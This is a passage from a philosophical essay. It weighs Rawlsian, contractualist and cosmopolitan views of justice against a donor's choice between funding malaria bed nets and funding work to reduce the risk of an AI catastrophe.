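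His use of groups gets closer to what most people would want here. He suggests that we might define the least advantaged as everyone with less than half the median income. If we apply this to lifetime welfare, the group has three people if there is no catastrophe and four if there is one. Its average is 14 in the first row, 20 in the second and 6 in the third. A donor who maximizes this average would choose aid if no catastrophe is coming, and prevention if a catastrophe is certain without it. The average reflects how many members are in the very worst position, but it also lets one member's gain make up for another's loss, which strict priority to the worst-off person forbids.

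### The doctor and the two patients

Harsanyi attacked the difference principle with a medical case. A doctor has two patients who are critically ill with pneumonia, and enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover completely with the drug. The second is dying of cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. Harsanyi says the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off. A utilitarian would give it to the other patient, who would benefit much more, and Harsanyi thinks this is also the common-sense choice.

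The result depends on how we decide who is less fortunate. Suppose we count good years over a whole life, and both patients have had 30 so far. If the healthy one gets the drug, the totals are 80 for him and 30 for the cancer patient. If the cancer patient gets it, they are 30 and 30.5. The lowest total is 30 either way, so leximin compares the higher totals and favours the healthy patient. But if the cancer patient has had only 29 good years, the lowest total is 29 without the drug and 29.5 with it, so he gets it. Harsanyi's objection therefore survives, but only if the cancer patient has had the worse life so far.

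Rawls replied in 1974 that he hadn't meant the principle for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students, because it was "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi called this a singularly inept defence. He said the same question arises for a whole country deciding whether scarce doctors and money should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a decision that might affect hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked whether Rawls seriously believed that the basic principles of morality change above a certain number of people.

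Rawls doesn't need such a number. A principle for the basic structure can apply to a tiny state's constitution but not to a gift that affects millions. Harsanyi's point about national health policy is harder to answer, because a country's health system is a major institution that affects people's prospects from birth. Rawls had set health care aside to deal with simpler cases first, so his theory was incomplete here.

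Arrow raises a similar problem. Maximin would apparently require medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if paying for them made everyone else poor. Rawls answered that such conflicts won't occur in practice, because the prospects of the worst off rise along with those of the better-off. Arrow thinks this is clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He adds that if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies.

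An AI catastrophe affects far more people than a hospital does, but that doesn't make the donor's grant part of a basic structure. If she accepts Rawls's reply to Harsanyi, she can't use the difference principle to choose between nets and AI research. If she applies it to her grant anyway, she has to accept that in cases like the doctor's, a small gain for the person with the worst life outweighs decades of life for everyone else.

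## Judging people's prospects before the risk or their fates after it

In the example of ten people, one small child dies at two unless she gets aid. Another child is secure, but a catastrophe would also kill her at two. Suppose the donor funds P (aid), and the chance of catastrophe is then 10%, as in the grant example. The secure child can expect 72.2 units of lifetime welfare, from a 90% chance of 80 and a 10% chance of 2. Judged by her prospects, she is among the best-off people in the world, but if the catastrophe happens, nobody will have had a worse life than hers.

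An *ex ante* judgement compares people's prospects before a risk resolves, and an *ex post* judgement compares what happens to them afterwards. A donor who gives priority to badly off people has to say whether she means badly off ex ante or ex post. Ex ante, a grant to A (work against an AI catastrophe) raises the secure child's expected welfare by 1.56 units, while aid raises the other child's by 16.2. The gap arises because the grant slightly reduces a risk that everyone shares, while malaria threatens far fewer people and a net does more for each of them. Ex post, a catastrophe would leave billions dead, most of whom had seemed fairly safe.

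### Scanlon's test

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if we can't justify it to each person it affects, a view called *contractualism*. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply this view to donors in Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023), where AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation. They ask what you could say to a desperately poor parent whose child may die because you gave your money to help prevent extinction instead.

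Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. People may object only on their own behalf, so five people can't combine their complaints into a larger one. An objection must also be strong compared with other people's objections to the alternatives.

In Scanlon's example, a technician named Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. You can free him only by cutting off the broadcast for ten minutes. Millions of viewers would each lose a little enjoyment, and with enough viewers the total loss might exceed his pain. But no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so you must free him.

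Numbers can still matter. If you can save either one person or two others, Scanlon thinks you should save the two, because otherwise the extra person could complain that you acted as if he weren't there. Fischer and his co-author extend this to a choice between saving Nora's life and saving some number of people from permanent paraplegia. They think you should save Nora if there is only one person on the other side, but each additional person should count for something, so at some point you should save the group. They don't think any number of paper cuts could outweigh Nora's death, because a paper cut is too trivial by comparison. Philosophers call this position *limited* or *partial aggregation*.

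### Amy and the two hundred

Donors deal in risks, so we next apply the test to probabilities. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove Amy's risk or the risk to the 200, but not both. Helping the 200 prevents two deaths on average and helping Amy prevents half a death, so helping the 200 has higher expected utility.

Fischer and his co-author use an ex ante version of contractualism, in which the strength of your claim depends largely on how much the act improves your own expected welfare. Amy's claim is then about 50 times as strong as anyone else's, and they think it probably outweighs all 200 combined, as Jones's did. Their view still allows you to help 1,000 people who each have a 49% chance of dying rather than one person with a 50% chance, so the person at greatest risk doesn't always take priority.

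Scanlon himself favours an ex post version. Fischer and his co-author prefer the ex ante one, partly because of an example about vaccination that they take from the philosopher Johann Frick. A vaccine given to millions of people will almost certainly harm a few of them badly, although it improves every recipient's prospects. Everyone therefore has reason to accept the programme ex ante, but ex post the people it harms seem to have a serious complaint, which could rule out a vaccine that most of us would want.

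### Living people and possible people

Bed nets and work to prevent extinction both protect people from death, and contractualists compare how much each reduces one person's risk. Rethink Priorities notes that people commonly assume such work might reduce the risk of extinction by one basis point, or one in 10,000. That would help everyone alive, but it would reduce each person's risk only by a tiny amount. A bed net reduces the risk more for the child who sleeps under it.

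Counting future people doesn't change the result, because any particular possible person will almost certainly never exist. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so a single couple could have about 700 quadrillion different children. If preventing extinction makes each of these possible children slightly more likely to exist, each has an extremely weak claim, and contractualists don't add the claims together. This argument also grants that people who may never exist have claims on us, which many philosophers deny.

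This argument would shock someone who thinks that future generations make up most of what is at stake. It also causes trouble in more ordinary cases. A Rethink Priorities reader recalled Derek Parfit's example of a camper who leaves broken glass in the woods, where a child cuts her foot on it twenty years later. Nobody could have known which child it would be, so no particular child had much of a claim on him. Fischer answered that we can still criticise the camper for being callous, but he thinks the future child could not reasonably object if the camper had to leave the glass to help someone in serious need. That seems right if the need is serious enough, but we would normally decide by comparing the injury with the need, and the number of children the camper might have injured matters little to that comparison.

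Fischer and his co-author concede that work to prevent extinction from AI beats bed nets, even under contractualism, if the catastrophe would threaten people now alive, the risk is high enough, and the donor can reduce it enough. They doubt that most people's estimates of the risk, and of how far anyone can reduce it, are high enough.

### How much an AI grant must reduce each person's risk

We can use trials of nets to estimate how high is high enough. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, summarises five trials with about 200,000 participants. In the groups without treated nets, 37.8 children per 1,000 died each year. Nets reduced deaths from all causes by 17%, or about 6.4 per 1,000. Most trials of nets lasted between six months and two years, according to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021).

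These trials are decades old, and far fewer children die now. If the death rate has halved and nets still prevent the same share of deaths, they avert about 3 deaths per 1,000 children a year, lowering each child's annual risk by 0.3 percentage points. A reader of the Rethink Priorities article reached a similar figure from GiveWell's data. Malaria typically kills under 0.3% of people a year where AMF works, and a net lasts about two years, so a net could reduce the average person's risk by at most 0.6 percentage points.

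One basis point is 0.01 percentage points, which is 30 to 60 times too small. Amy's risk was 50 times that of each of the 200, so someone who would help Amy has about as much reason to choose the net. The gap is even wider if "one basis point" means one ten-thousandth of the existing risk, as Fischer and his co-author seem to intend when they multiply the two figures. That would cut a 10% risk by only 0.001 percentage points.

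To match the net, an AI grant would have to remove the following share of the total risk.

| A living person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe | Share to remove, to match one year under a net | Share to remove, to match two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | Impossible |
| 2% | 15% | 30% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 3% |

Current median estimates of AI risk mostly lie between 2% and 10%, though a living person's own risk of dying from AI is probably lower. Even so, a child in a malarial region could be in more danger from AI than from malaria. She could still have a stronger claim to a bed net than to work on AI safety, because the net would reduce her risk of dying by more.

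In the grant example, A reduces everyone's risk by two percentage points, so ex ante contractualism selects A. Counting only people now alive, a real grant of $5.5 million would have the same expected utility as spending the money on nets if it reduced the risk by one in eight million. For an ex ante contractualist, however, it would have to reduce the risk by about one in 330 to match a single net used for one year. If it reduced the risk by one in 10,000, the contractualist would still choose the nets, even though the grant would save 800,000 people in expectation, compared with 1,000 for the nets.

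### Who will get the net

The calculation assumes that a particular child will sleep under the net. But a donor to AMF doesn't know which child, and Fischer and his co-author compare her donation to giving nets to randomly chosen people in a region. If her nets reach only one in 30 of the children who might receive them, each child's risk falls by 0.01 points, the same as for one basis point of AI work. *Effect of Investment in Malaria Control on Child Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa* estimates that 1,000 additional nets save only 0.625 lives, or about 0.06 points per net. The estimate is low partly because families don't use every net and partly because it covers only deaths from malaria. The donor's ignorance weakens the case for nets, although it doesn't change how many children they save.

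The comparison also depends on whether we judge donations one at a time or together. The same reader pointed out that $100,000 could hardly reduce anyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by a whole percentage point, but that many people worried about AI think $100 million a year might. More money for nets mostly protects more children, while more money for AI safety can further reduce everyone's risk. A foundation that treats its whole budget as one act might therefore choose AI work, even if each small donor, judging only her own donation, should buy nets.

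Some people gain much more from a net than others. If 30% of people with weakened immune systems catch malaria in a year and half of those die, a net could reduce their risk of death by up to 15 percentage points, which hardly any AI programme could match. Fischer agreed that these were the right probabilities to argue about. He thinks the numbers will favour AMF because he is pessimistic about reducing AI risk.

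### Saving the person we can name

Ex ante contractualism faces a well-known objection about *statistical lives*, meaning people we know will die although we can't say who they are. One of Rethink Priorities' readers imagined two missiles. The first will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a field. The second will kill 1,000 people somewhere in the world's large cities. You can shoot down only one. Each city dweller has a tiny chance of being among the 1,000, so under ex ante contractualism Bob has by far the strongest claim and you should save him, which most of us would find appalling.

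Another reader applied the same objection to bed nets. In the reader's example, Mary will die of a rare disease unless somebody spends $1 billion on a cure, or about $3 per American. Losing $3 is trivial compared with dying, so everyone should pay. But at GiveWell's price, spending the $1 billion on nets would save about 180,000 people from malaria. The nets would reduce each child's risk by less than one percentage point, while the cure would reduce Mary's by nearly 100. A strict ex ante contractualist should therefore choose Mary over the nets, contrary to the article's title.

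Fischer replies that donors could apply contractualism only to options they take seriously, which would leave out Mary's cure. He also endorsed a third reader's suggestion that a small chance of death might always be relevant to a large one, so that enough small chances can add up to outweigh it. That would let the nets outweigh Mary's cure, but also let the 200 outweigh Amy. Eight billion people who each gain one basis point of safety could then outweigh the children who need nets. It is hard to see how a contractualist could add up small risks of malaria without also adding up small risks from AI.

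Fischer considers the problem bad but not fatal. He thinks every moral theory has some terrible implications, and he wants donors to look for options that several theories support. He offers his argument as a reason for people who give contractualism some credence not to spend everything on existential risk, which is much weaker than concluding that they should spend everything on nets.

### Choosing as one would with full information

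An argument in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) explains what is wrong with saving Bob. Adam and Bill are ten-year-olds who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them medicine. One medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other leaves one boy with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each boy has an even chance of full sight.

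The risky medicine is better for each boy in expectation (0.825 against 0.8). Under the *ex ante Pareto* principle, Teresa should choose whatever gives everyone the best prospects, so she should use the risky medicine. But she cares especially about whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which boy would lose, Bill or Adam, she would give both the safe medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should give them the safe medicine now, since she already knows what she would choose with full information.

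Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for the objection that the risky medicine at least gives both boys a fair chance of full sight. If having had a fair chance makes the bad result less unfair, Teresa can count that as part of the result and then ask which medicine she would choose. Her choice depends on how much having had the chance is worth to a boy who can barely see.

The same reasoning applies to the missiles. If you knew who the 1,000 victims would be, you would save them, whoever they were, so you should save them now. This reasoning also strengthens the case for nets. A donor who bought thousands of nets and knew everything could name particular children who would die without them. Each of those children has a claim to decades of life, rather than to a 0.3-point reduction in risk.

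However, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle doesn't settle the choice between A and P. With full information, the donor would choose P in states 1 and 3 of the grant example, where her grant can't affect whether there is a catastrophe, and A in state 2, so she can't infer one answer that holds in every state. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their argument has no force when everyone's fate is perfectly correlated, and an extinction that kills everyone at once is about as close to that as a real risk could be.

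### When everyone shares one fate

Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that taking an ex post view usually doesn't strengthen the case for preventing a catastrophe, even though the catastrophe would kill billions of real people. In her example, Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 people in expectation.

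Judged before the risk (ex ante), each patient gains almost a whole life and each citizen gains a one-in-two-million chance of avoiding death. To decide whether such small claims can be added together and weighed against large ones, Curran asks whether you may refuse to bear the smaller harm to spare someone the larger. Suppose a child is choking across the road, and you would run a tiny risk of being killed by a car if you crossed to help. You have to cross, so by this test a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to an almost certain death, and the citizens' claims can't be added together against the patients'.

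For the ex post view, Curran first supposes that each citizen faces a separate risk. About 100 of them would die without the research and 50 with it. Arthur could tell the ten patients that he let them die to save about 50 others, so this view would favor the research. But the citizens face the AI risk together, so either nobody dies or 100 million do, and Arthur is almost certain that his research will save no one. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million complaints for how unlikely the research is to make a difference, which leaves each one too weak to compete with a patient's.

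The same change would reverse the result for one basis point of extinction risk. If everyone alive had a separate chance of dying, the grant would almost certainly save about 800,000 people, far more than the nets. If everyone shares the risk, there is a 99.99% chance that the grant saves nobody, though the expected number of deaths is the same. Curran thinks this difference matters because Arthur has to justify himself by what he can reasonably expect to happen, and an average doesn't happen to anyone. But it is strange to put less effort into preventing a disaster because it would kill everybody together.

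She says long-term work produces weak claims because we can reduce the risk only slightly, however large it is. Her test might nevertheless favour A in the grant example. Few people would say you must accept a 2% chance of death to save a stranger, so a claim of that size could be relevant to a child's certain death, and eight billion such claims would easily outweigh it. The test would exclude a one-in-eight-million risk. One in 10,000 is harder to judge, though most people would probably still say you should help the choking child.

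A defender of AI work could change the order of the steps, first asking whether deaths from AI are relevant to the patients' deaths, which they are, and discounting for probability only after adding them up. Curran replies with a new flight path that would save many passengers time but carry a tiny risk of a plane crashing onto an island's only inhabitant. If relevance comes first, the route would be forbidden no matter how small the risk, because lost time is never relevant to death. This is a good objection to applying that order everywhere, but it has less force where both sides face death, as in the choice between nets and AI safety.

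Curran also notes that her reasoning seems to count against many ordinary precautions, including some against natural disasters. She doesn't think this proves contractualists are right to neglect them. A plausible moral theory should require us to save Jones, or someone like him, and should at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects no theory can consistently do both.

### Fates worse than death

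Contractualists consider both how bad each person's fate would be and how likely it is, so a tiny risk of something terrible can produce a strong claim. Fischer and his co-author imagine that you can reduce either one person's chance of being tortured for 50 years and then killed from 0.02% to 0.01%, or another person's chance of dying now from 20% to 10%. The second reduction is 1,000 times larger, but they find it plausible that the first person has the stronger claim. For that to follow from expected welfare alone, being tortured and then killed would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as dying now.

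Some work on suffering risks might therefore take priority over bed nets even when ordinary extinction work doesn't. Fischer and his co-author doubt this, because an AI system would have to be misaligned in a very specific way, gain great power and be able to cause suffering far worse than death. They also think that contractualists may ignore extremely small probabilities, because the point of discounting is to find what we can reasonably justify to one another. They ask us to imagine telling a child that we let her catch malaria to slightly reduce an already minute chance that a malicious AI would torment people in the future.

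That justification does sound strained, but so would telling the future victim that her chance of torture was too small to count. Ignoring small probabilities could also weaken the case for nets, since any one child's chance of dying from malaria is small. One reader suggested looking for people already in such conditions, like victims of human trafficking or people with cluster headaches, which are among the most painful illnesses. Fischer agreed that contractualists have a case for other priorities like these. If the donor can find such a person and reliably end her suffering, she could have a stronger claim than a child without a net or the possible victims of an AI system.

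## Whether priority to the worst off crosses borders

Most of the world's poorest people live outside donors' home countries. To justify helping them by the difference principle, a donor must assume that the principle applies between societies as well as within them, which Rawls denied. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) gave well-governed societies a more limited duty to help badly placed ones. Several philosophers who accept much of his theory think his own reasons support more extensive duties across borders.

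### A second original position

Rawls uses the original position twice, first for the institutions of a single society and then for relations between societies. The second time, the parties represent *peoples*, meaning societies with their own governments and political cultures. They don't know their people's strength, natural resources or level of economic development, or the size of its territory or population, but they do know that its conditions are good enough for a constitutional democracy.

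While the parties in a single society choose between rival theories of justice, these representatives debate only how to interpret eight principles that Rawls takes largely from the traditions of international law. Peoples are to respect one another's independence, treat one another as equals, keep treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence, observe limits in war and honour human rights. They also have a duty to help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent regime.

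The list does not include a difference principle. It also leaves out utilitarianism, because Rawls thinks no people would agree to bear hardships whenever another people gained more. He also rejects a world government because, like Kant, he expects it would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

### The duty of assistance

The duty to help other peoples is the closest Rawls comes to giving priority to the world's worst off. It applies to *burdened societies*, which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to sustain just or decent institutions. A *decent* society must respect human rights, leave its neighbours in peace and give its members a real part in political decisions, but it need not be liberal.

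The duty aims to help a burdened society manage its own affairs reasonably well. Once it can, other peoples owe it nothing more, even if it is still relatively poor. Rawls compares this limit to the limit on what a society must save for its descendants.

Rawls doubts that money alone will achieve the target. He thinks a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture. Japan has done very well with few natural resources, while Argentina has had serious difficulties despite having plenty. Rawls also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who studied four famines in Africa and Asia and found that food production hadn't fallen far enough to cause famine under a decent government. The governments had failed to distribute the available food. Rawls therefore wants well-governed peoples to press for human rights, including equal justice for women. The Indian state of Kerala expanded women's education,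 property rights and role in politics, and its birth rate fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991. China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0 over the same period under coercive limits on family size.

A grant for mosquito nets fits this duty only loosely. Nets keep children alive, but they don't give a country honest courts or a competent health ministry. A donor following Rawls might do better to fund those institutions, although it is much harder to measure whether such grants work. But a country that lets many of its people die of hunger and preventable disease has hardly reached the duty's target, so the needs of the extremely poor do fall within it.

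Kamminga notes that the duty seems to require rich countries to support poor states far more generously than they have so far. *Global justice without end?* (2005) accepts Rawls's idea of a cutoff but argues that he sets it too low. On that view, aid should continue until a society respects its members' right to an adequate standard of living, not just to bare subsistence.

### Two countries that choose differently

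Rawls defends the cutoff with two examples, each comparing two liberal or decent countries that start with equal wealth and population. In one, the first country decides to industrialise and save more, while the second prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich as the second.

In the other example, two countries have fast-growing populations and give women equal justice. In the first, women come to flourish in politics and business, population growth gradually falls to zero, and wealth rises. In the second, women freely hold religious and social values that favour larger families. Again, the first country ends up twice as rich as the second.

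A global egalitarian principle with no cutoff would require the richer country to pay taxes to the poorer one for as long as the gap lasted. Rawls considers that unacceptable because both peoples were free to decide and should take responsibility for the results.

This argument is persuasive if we think of each people as one agent that chose its own path, but less so if we think of a girl born in the pastoral country forty years after the decision. Within a society, Rawls doesn't let the class a child is born into determine her chances. He could answer that this girl already has enough, since her country has just or decent institutions. But that answer doesn't apply to a child in a burdened society, and neither do his two examples. They support stopping aid at some point, but not withholding it before then.

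Rawls more or less accepts this. He says a global principle has understandable appeal in a world with so much injustice and crippling poverty. He adds that an egalitarian principle with a suitable target might differ from his duty of assistance mainly in practical matters of tax and administration. A donor deciding what to do about malaria this year could easily make the same grant under either one.

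Rawls and cosmopolitans would still disagree if every society had just institutions. Suppose the poorest groups in two such societies have 30 and 50 units of welfare, and a transfer could change this to 35 and 48 without making either society unjust. Cosmopolitans would want the transfer because their ultimate concern is how well individuals live. Rawls is indifferent to it because his concern at the international level is whether each society is just and stable.

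### Beitz on natural resources and trade

The philosopher Charles Beitz argued for extending Rawls's principles across borders in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He first imagines a world without trade, where each country lives off its own labour and resources. Some have ample resources and prosper, while others remain poor despite their best efforts. Nobody deserves to be born in a resource-rich country, he argues, so parties who didn't know what resources their own territory held would agree to share them, to give every society a fair chance of meeting its members' needs and building just institutions.

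Beitz then argues that countries that trade on a large scale already take part in a worldwide system of cooperation. The difference principle is supposed to govern how people divide the gains from cooperation, so he concludes that it should apply to the whole world.

Rawls replies that a country's political culture matters more than its resources, so the uneven distribution of resources causes no difficulty. This may be right about what makes countries rich, but a child has no more control over her country's political culture than over its oil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, many commentators consider Rawls inconsistent here, because membership of a state is itself morally arbitrary. Pogge (1994) argues in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* that it hardly matters whether someone is born in Kansas or Iowa, but it matters a great deal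 whether she is born a Mexican or an American citizen.

### Pogge's tax on resources

One remedy is a single global original position, in which the parties represent individuals and don't know which country they will live in. A party who reasoned as Rawls's parties do would then worry about being one of the poorest people in the world, not just one of the poorest in a rich country. Several philosophers, including Pogge, have explored this approach. In 1994, however, Pogge took on the harder task of showing that even representatives of peoples would choose something more egalitarian than Rawls's list.

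Pogge proposed a global resources tax. Each people would keep full control of the resources in its territory but pay a tax on whatever it extracted, and the tax could also cover pollution. The money would go towards education, health care, land and jobs for the global poor. He suggested raising up to 1% of world product, which was then about $270 billion a year. A $2 charge on each barrel of oil would have raised about a sixth of that. Divided among the poorest billion people, the full $270 billion would have come to about 74 cents each a day. Governments would collect the tax and pass the money on through a body such as the World Bank, so the tax wouldn't require a world government.

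Suppose a representative thinks her people would prefer, even slightly, to be better off. Pogge argues that she should then accept the tax, whether she considers the average result or the worst one. Her country would gain from the tax if it turned out to be poor and lose if it turned out to be rich, but a given sum matters less to the rich. To block this argument, Rawls has to assume that peoples don't care at all about their standard of living beyond what just institutions need. Pogge finds that odd, because the point of having just institutions is to benefit the people who live under them.

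Pogge was responding to an earlier lecture. In the 1999 book, Rawls lists the well-being of citizens among the interests that liberal peoples try to protect, which seems to give Pogge the premise he wanted. Rawls could say that he means only a decent level of well-being. But then the representatives wouldn't care about wealth above that level, so they would have no strong reason to refuse the tax either.

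Pogge also makes an argument that doesn't depend on an original position. In *“Assisting” the global poor* (Pogge 2004), he calls it a serious error to discuss what we owe the poor mainly as donations and assistance. He has argued elsewhere that rich countries help keep people poor through the rules they impose on the world economy. One rule lets whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources, which rewards people for seizing power and helps them keep it. If Pogge is right, citizens of rich countries must stop the harm and compensate for it, and even someone who thinks distributive justice stops at the border should agree. But his argument needs evidence about what causes poverty, and Rawls's claim about political culture is a rival explanation. Both could be partly true, since a bad global rule can do more damage in a country with weak institutions.

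### Nagel and Freeman on shared institutions

In 2005, the philosopher Thomas Nagel denied that the arbitrariness of birth is enough to create duties of equality. As Mráz (2010) explains in *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, Nagel thinks these duties arise only if a political authority coerces people and what it imposes is attributable to them. A state meets both conditions because it makes its citizens obey laws that it enacts in their name. They can therefore demand a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. On Nagel's view, no global authority stands in this relation to everyone, and trade bodies are bargains between governments that each act for their own citizens.

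On Nagel's account, a state needn't justify its wealth to a migrant turned back by its border guard, because the guard coerces her but doesn't claim to act in her name. By the same reasoning, a conqueror who openly ruled for his own benefit would owe his subjects less equality than a government that claimed to represent them. But it seems more natural to say that he owes them at least as much and is failing to provide it.

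Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls's collected papers, argues on the basis of cooperation that the difference principle applies only within a country. On his account, the principle is for designing the laws of property, contract and taxation that make an economy possible, and a political authority has to enact those laws and adjust them together. Trade between countries relies on the property laws each country already has. Without a global lawmaker, there is nobody to apply the principle globally and no single system of laws to apply it to.

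Under Pogge's tax, governments could redistribute wealth without such a lawmaker. Freeman could reply that this would be a treaty between peoples rather than a choice of one economy's basic rules. He may be right about the purpose of the difference principle, but that doesn't explain why the absence of global institutions should excuse us from creating any. Rawls himself says individuals have a duty to help establish just institutions where there are none.

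Nagel still thinks we owe at least a minimal concern to people who face starvation or an early death from easily preventable disease, wherever they live. Malaria is such a disease, so a donor can buy bed nets for Nagel's reasons without believing in global distributive justice.

### What the border does to the choice of cause

Under a global difference principle, the extremely poor become the reference group. The principle still applies to institutions, so it supports reforms such as Pogge's tax more directly than it supports a single donation. If the donor applies it to her grant anyway, she should judge both causes by what they do for the poorest people, who would also die in an AI catastrophe.

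Under the duty of assistance, well-governed peoples owe aid to burdened societies until those societies can sustain just or decent institutions. The duty doesn't include AI safety, though a catastrophe would destroy the institutions that the aid is meant to build. A purely domestic difference principle gives priority to the poorest compatriots, so it requires neither a clinic abroad nor a global safety project.

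The table shows how much the border matters. It gives the amount by which a $5.5 million grant must reduce the chance of extinction to save as many lives, in expectation, as the same money spent on the main alternative. It counts only people now alive, and the figure for the whole world comes from the discussion of expected utility. For Americans, the alternative is domestic safety spending at $1 million per life, since US agencies often pay more than that.

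| Whose lives count | Rival use of the money | Lives the rival saves | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (8 billion) | Mosquito nets | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| The extremely poor (811 million) | Mosquito nets | 1,000 | About 1 in 800,000 |
| Americans (330 million) | Safety measures at home | 5.5 | 1 in 60 million |

Counting only the extremely poor makes the requirement about ten times stricter, because protecting the other nine-tenths of humanity no longer counts in favor of AI work. Counting only Americans makes the requirement more than seven times easier to meet than counting everyone does. AI work then protects far fewer of the people who count, but nets are no longer in the comparison, and the remaining ways to save lives are expensive. So someone who thinks we should help only our compatriots no longer has the usual reason to prefer nets, and most of the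 case for AI safety still applies.

These calculations compare expected lives and don't apply the difference principle. But they fit Rawls's separate principle of the common interest, which covers public safety.

### A risk that compatriots and foreigners share

An AI catastrophe would kill people in every country, so a government can want to prevent it without caring about foreigners. Borders still matter when countries decide who should pay. If saving a life cost as much in a country of one million people as it does in the United States, a $5.5 million grant would have to cut the risk by about one in 180,000 to be worth the money to that country's own citizens. Small countries therefore have a reason to wait for larger ones to act, and even a large country ignores most of the benefit if it counts only its own people.

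In Rawls's second original position, the representatives of peoples also agree on organisations for trade, lending and keeping the peace, to which larger peoples contribute more. None of them knows whether her people is large or small, so a shared programme against AI catastrophe would be in everyone's interest. Such a programme would fit Rawls's scheme better as one of these organisations than as assistance to burdened societies.

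Borders matter in another way if people in a few countries build dangerous AI systems and everyone bears the risk. A farmer in Malawi can object to this without claiming a share of anyone's wealth, because she is asking others not to endanger her. Nagel's view allows that complaint, since he doesn't think the duty not to harm people depends on sharing a state with them. If AI risk is as high as the surveys suggest, it is also easier to identify who is creating it than to show which trade rules cause poverty. But the complaint is against AI companies and the governments that could restrain them, so it doesn't show that a donor with no part in building these systems owes it to the farmer to fund AI safety rather than a bed net.

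### Sharing the benefits of AI

Recent work on AI and global justice is mostly about benefits instead. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Both work at Google DeepMind, though they say the views are their own. They begin with obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons invented in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. By contrast, Volvo let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt royalty-free after one of its engineers invented it in 1959.

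Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments, and several of them follow the dispute between Rawls and his critics:

- Human rights require access to essential goods, and technology is often the best way to provide them. Like the duty of assistance, this claim ends once people's basic needs are met.
- Those who control a technology can often do enormous good at a relatively small cost to themselves.
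- Life chances depend on birthplace. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. This argument has no cutoff, because it applies whenever people's prospects are unequal through no fault of their own.
- Inventors draw on knowledge and labour from all over the world, so they owe something in return.
- The world economy involves cooperation and coercion on a large scale and shapes people's lives without their consent, so principles of justice apply to it, as Beitz and Pogge argued.

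The paper doesn't need to settle whether Rawls was right about the border, since someone who rejects one argument may accept another. To get such broad agreement, its conclusion has to be fairly weak. Everyone is entitled to something significant, but inventors may be entitled to more, and the paper doesn't say how much anyone should get. It rejects only the claim that inventors may keep all the benefits, so it falls well short of supporting a global difference principle.

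Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the control of risk as a separate question. They mention, but do not develop, the idea that people endangered by a technology may deserve compensation. This might work for an industrial accident, but nobody could collect compensation after extinction, so developers would have to pay in advance or reduce the danger.

Their argument does bear on the grant example, because the poor could fare very differently in state 1, where no catastrophe occurs, depending on how AI develops. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy. A donor who cares about the worst off could therefore fund a third kind of project, such as AI tools for clinics that commercial developers ignore, or a trust that pays everyone a share of AI profits.

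Such projects can conflict with safety. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list the open release of AI models among the ways to spread benefits, but people who want to do harm can download those models too. They accept that developers may have to restrict knowledge of dangerous technologies, and suggest sharing the benefits through tools and services instead. A clinic in a poor country could then use an AI system without holding a copy of it, but would depend on the developer to keep the service running.

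## What Rawls says is owed to later generations

Rawls applied the difference principle within a society, but not between societies or generations. He thought that justice between generations puts ethical theory to "severe if not impossible tests", as Picchio (2024) notes in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*. He mainly discussed how much of its income a society should save and invest in schools, machines and buildings for people who will live later. His answer matters to a donor because an AI catastrophe could destroy everything those people would inherit.

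### Why the difference principle forbids saving

Within a society, entrepreneurs may earn more than unskilled workers if this also makes the workers better off. Generations that never meet can't make such a bargain. If people in 1900 lived frugally so that people in 2000 could be rich, those in 2000 couldn't send anything back. In *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, Brandstedt (2016) treats this lack of reciprocity as a challenge to Rawls's whole theory and tries to meet it by reinterpreting the theory.

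Harsanyi argued that the difference principle requires zero net saving, meaning no investment beyond what replaces worn-out capital. Technology improves, so later generations will be much richer even without net saving, as long as the population doesn't grow too fast. Any net saving would therefore take resources from a poorer generation and give them to richer ones.

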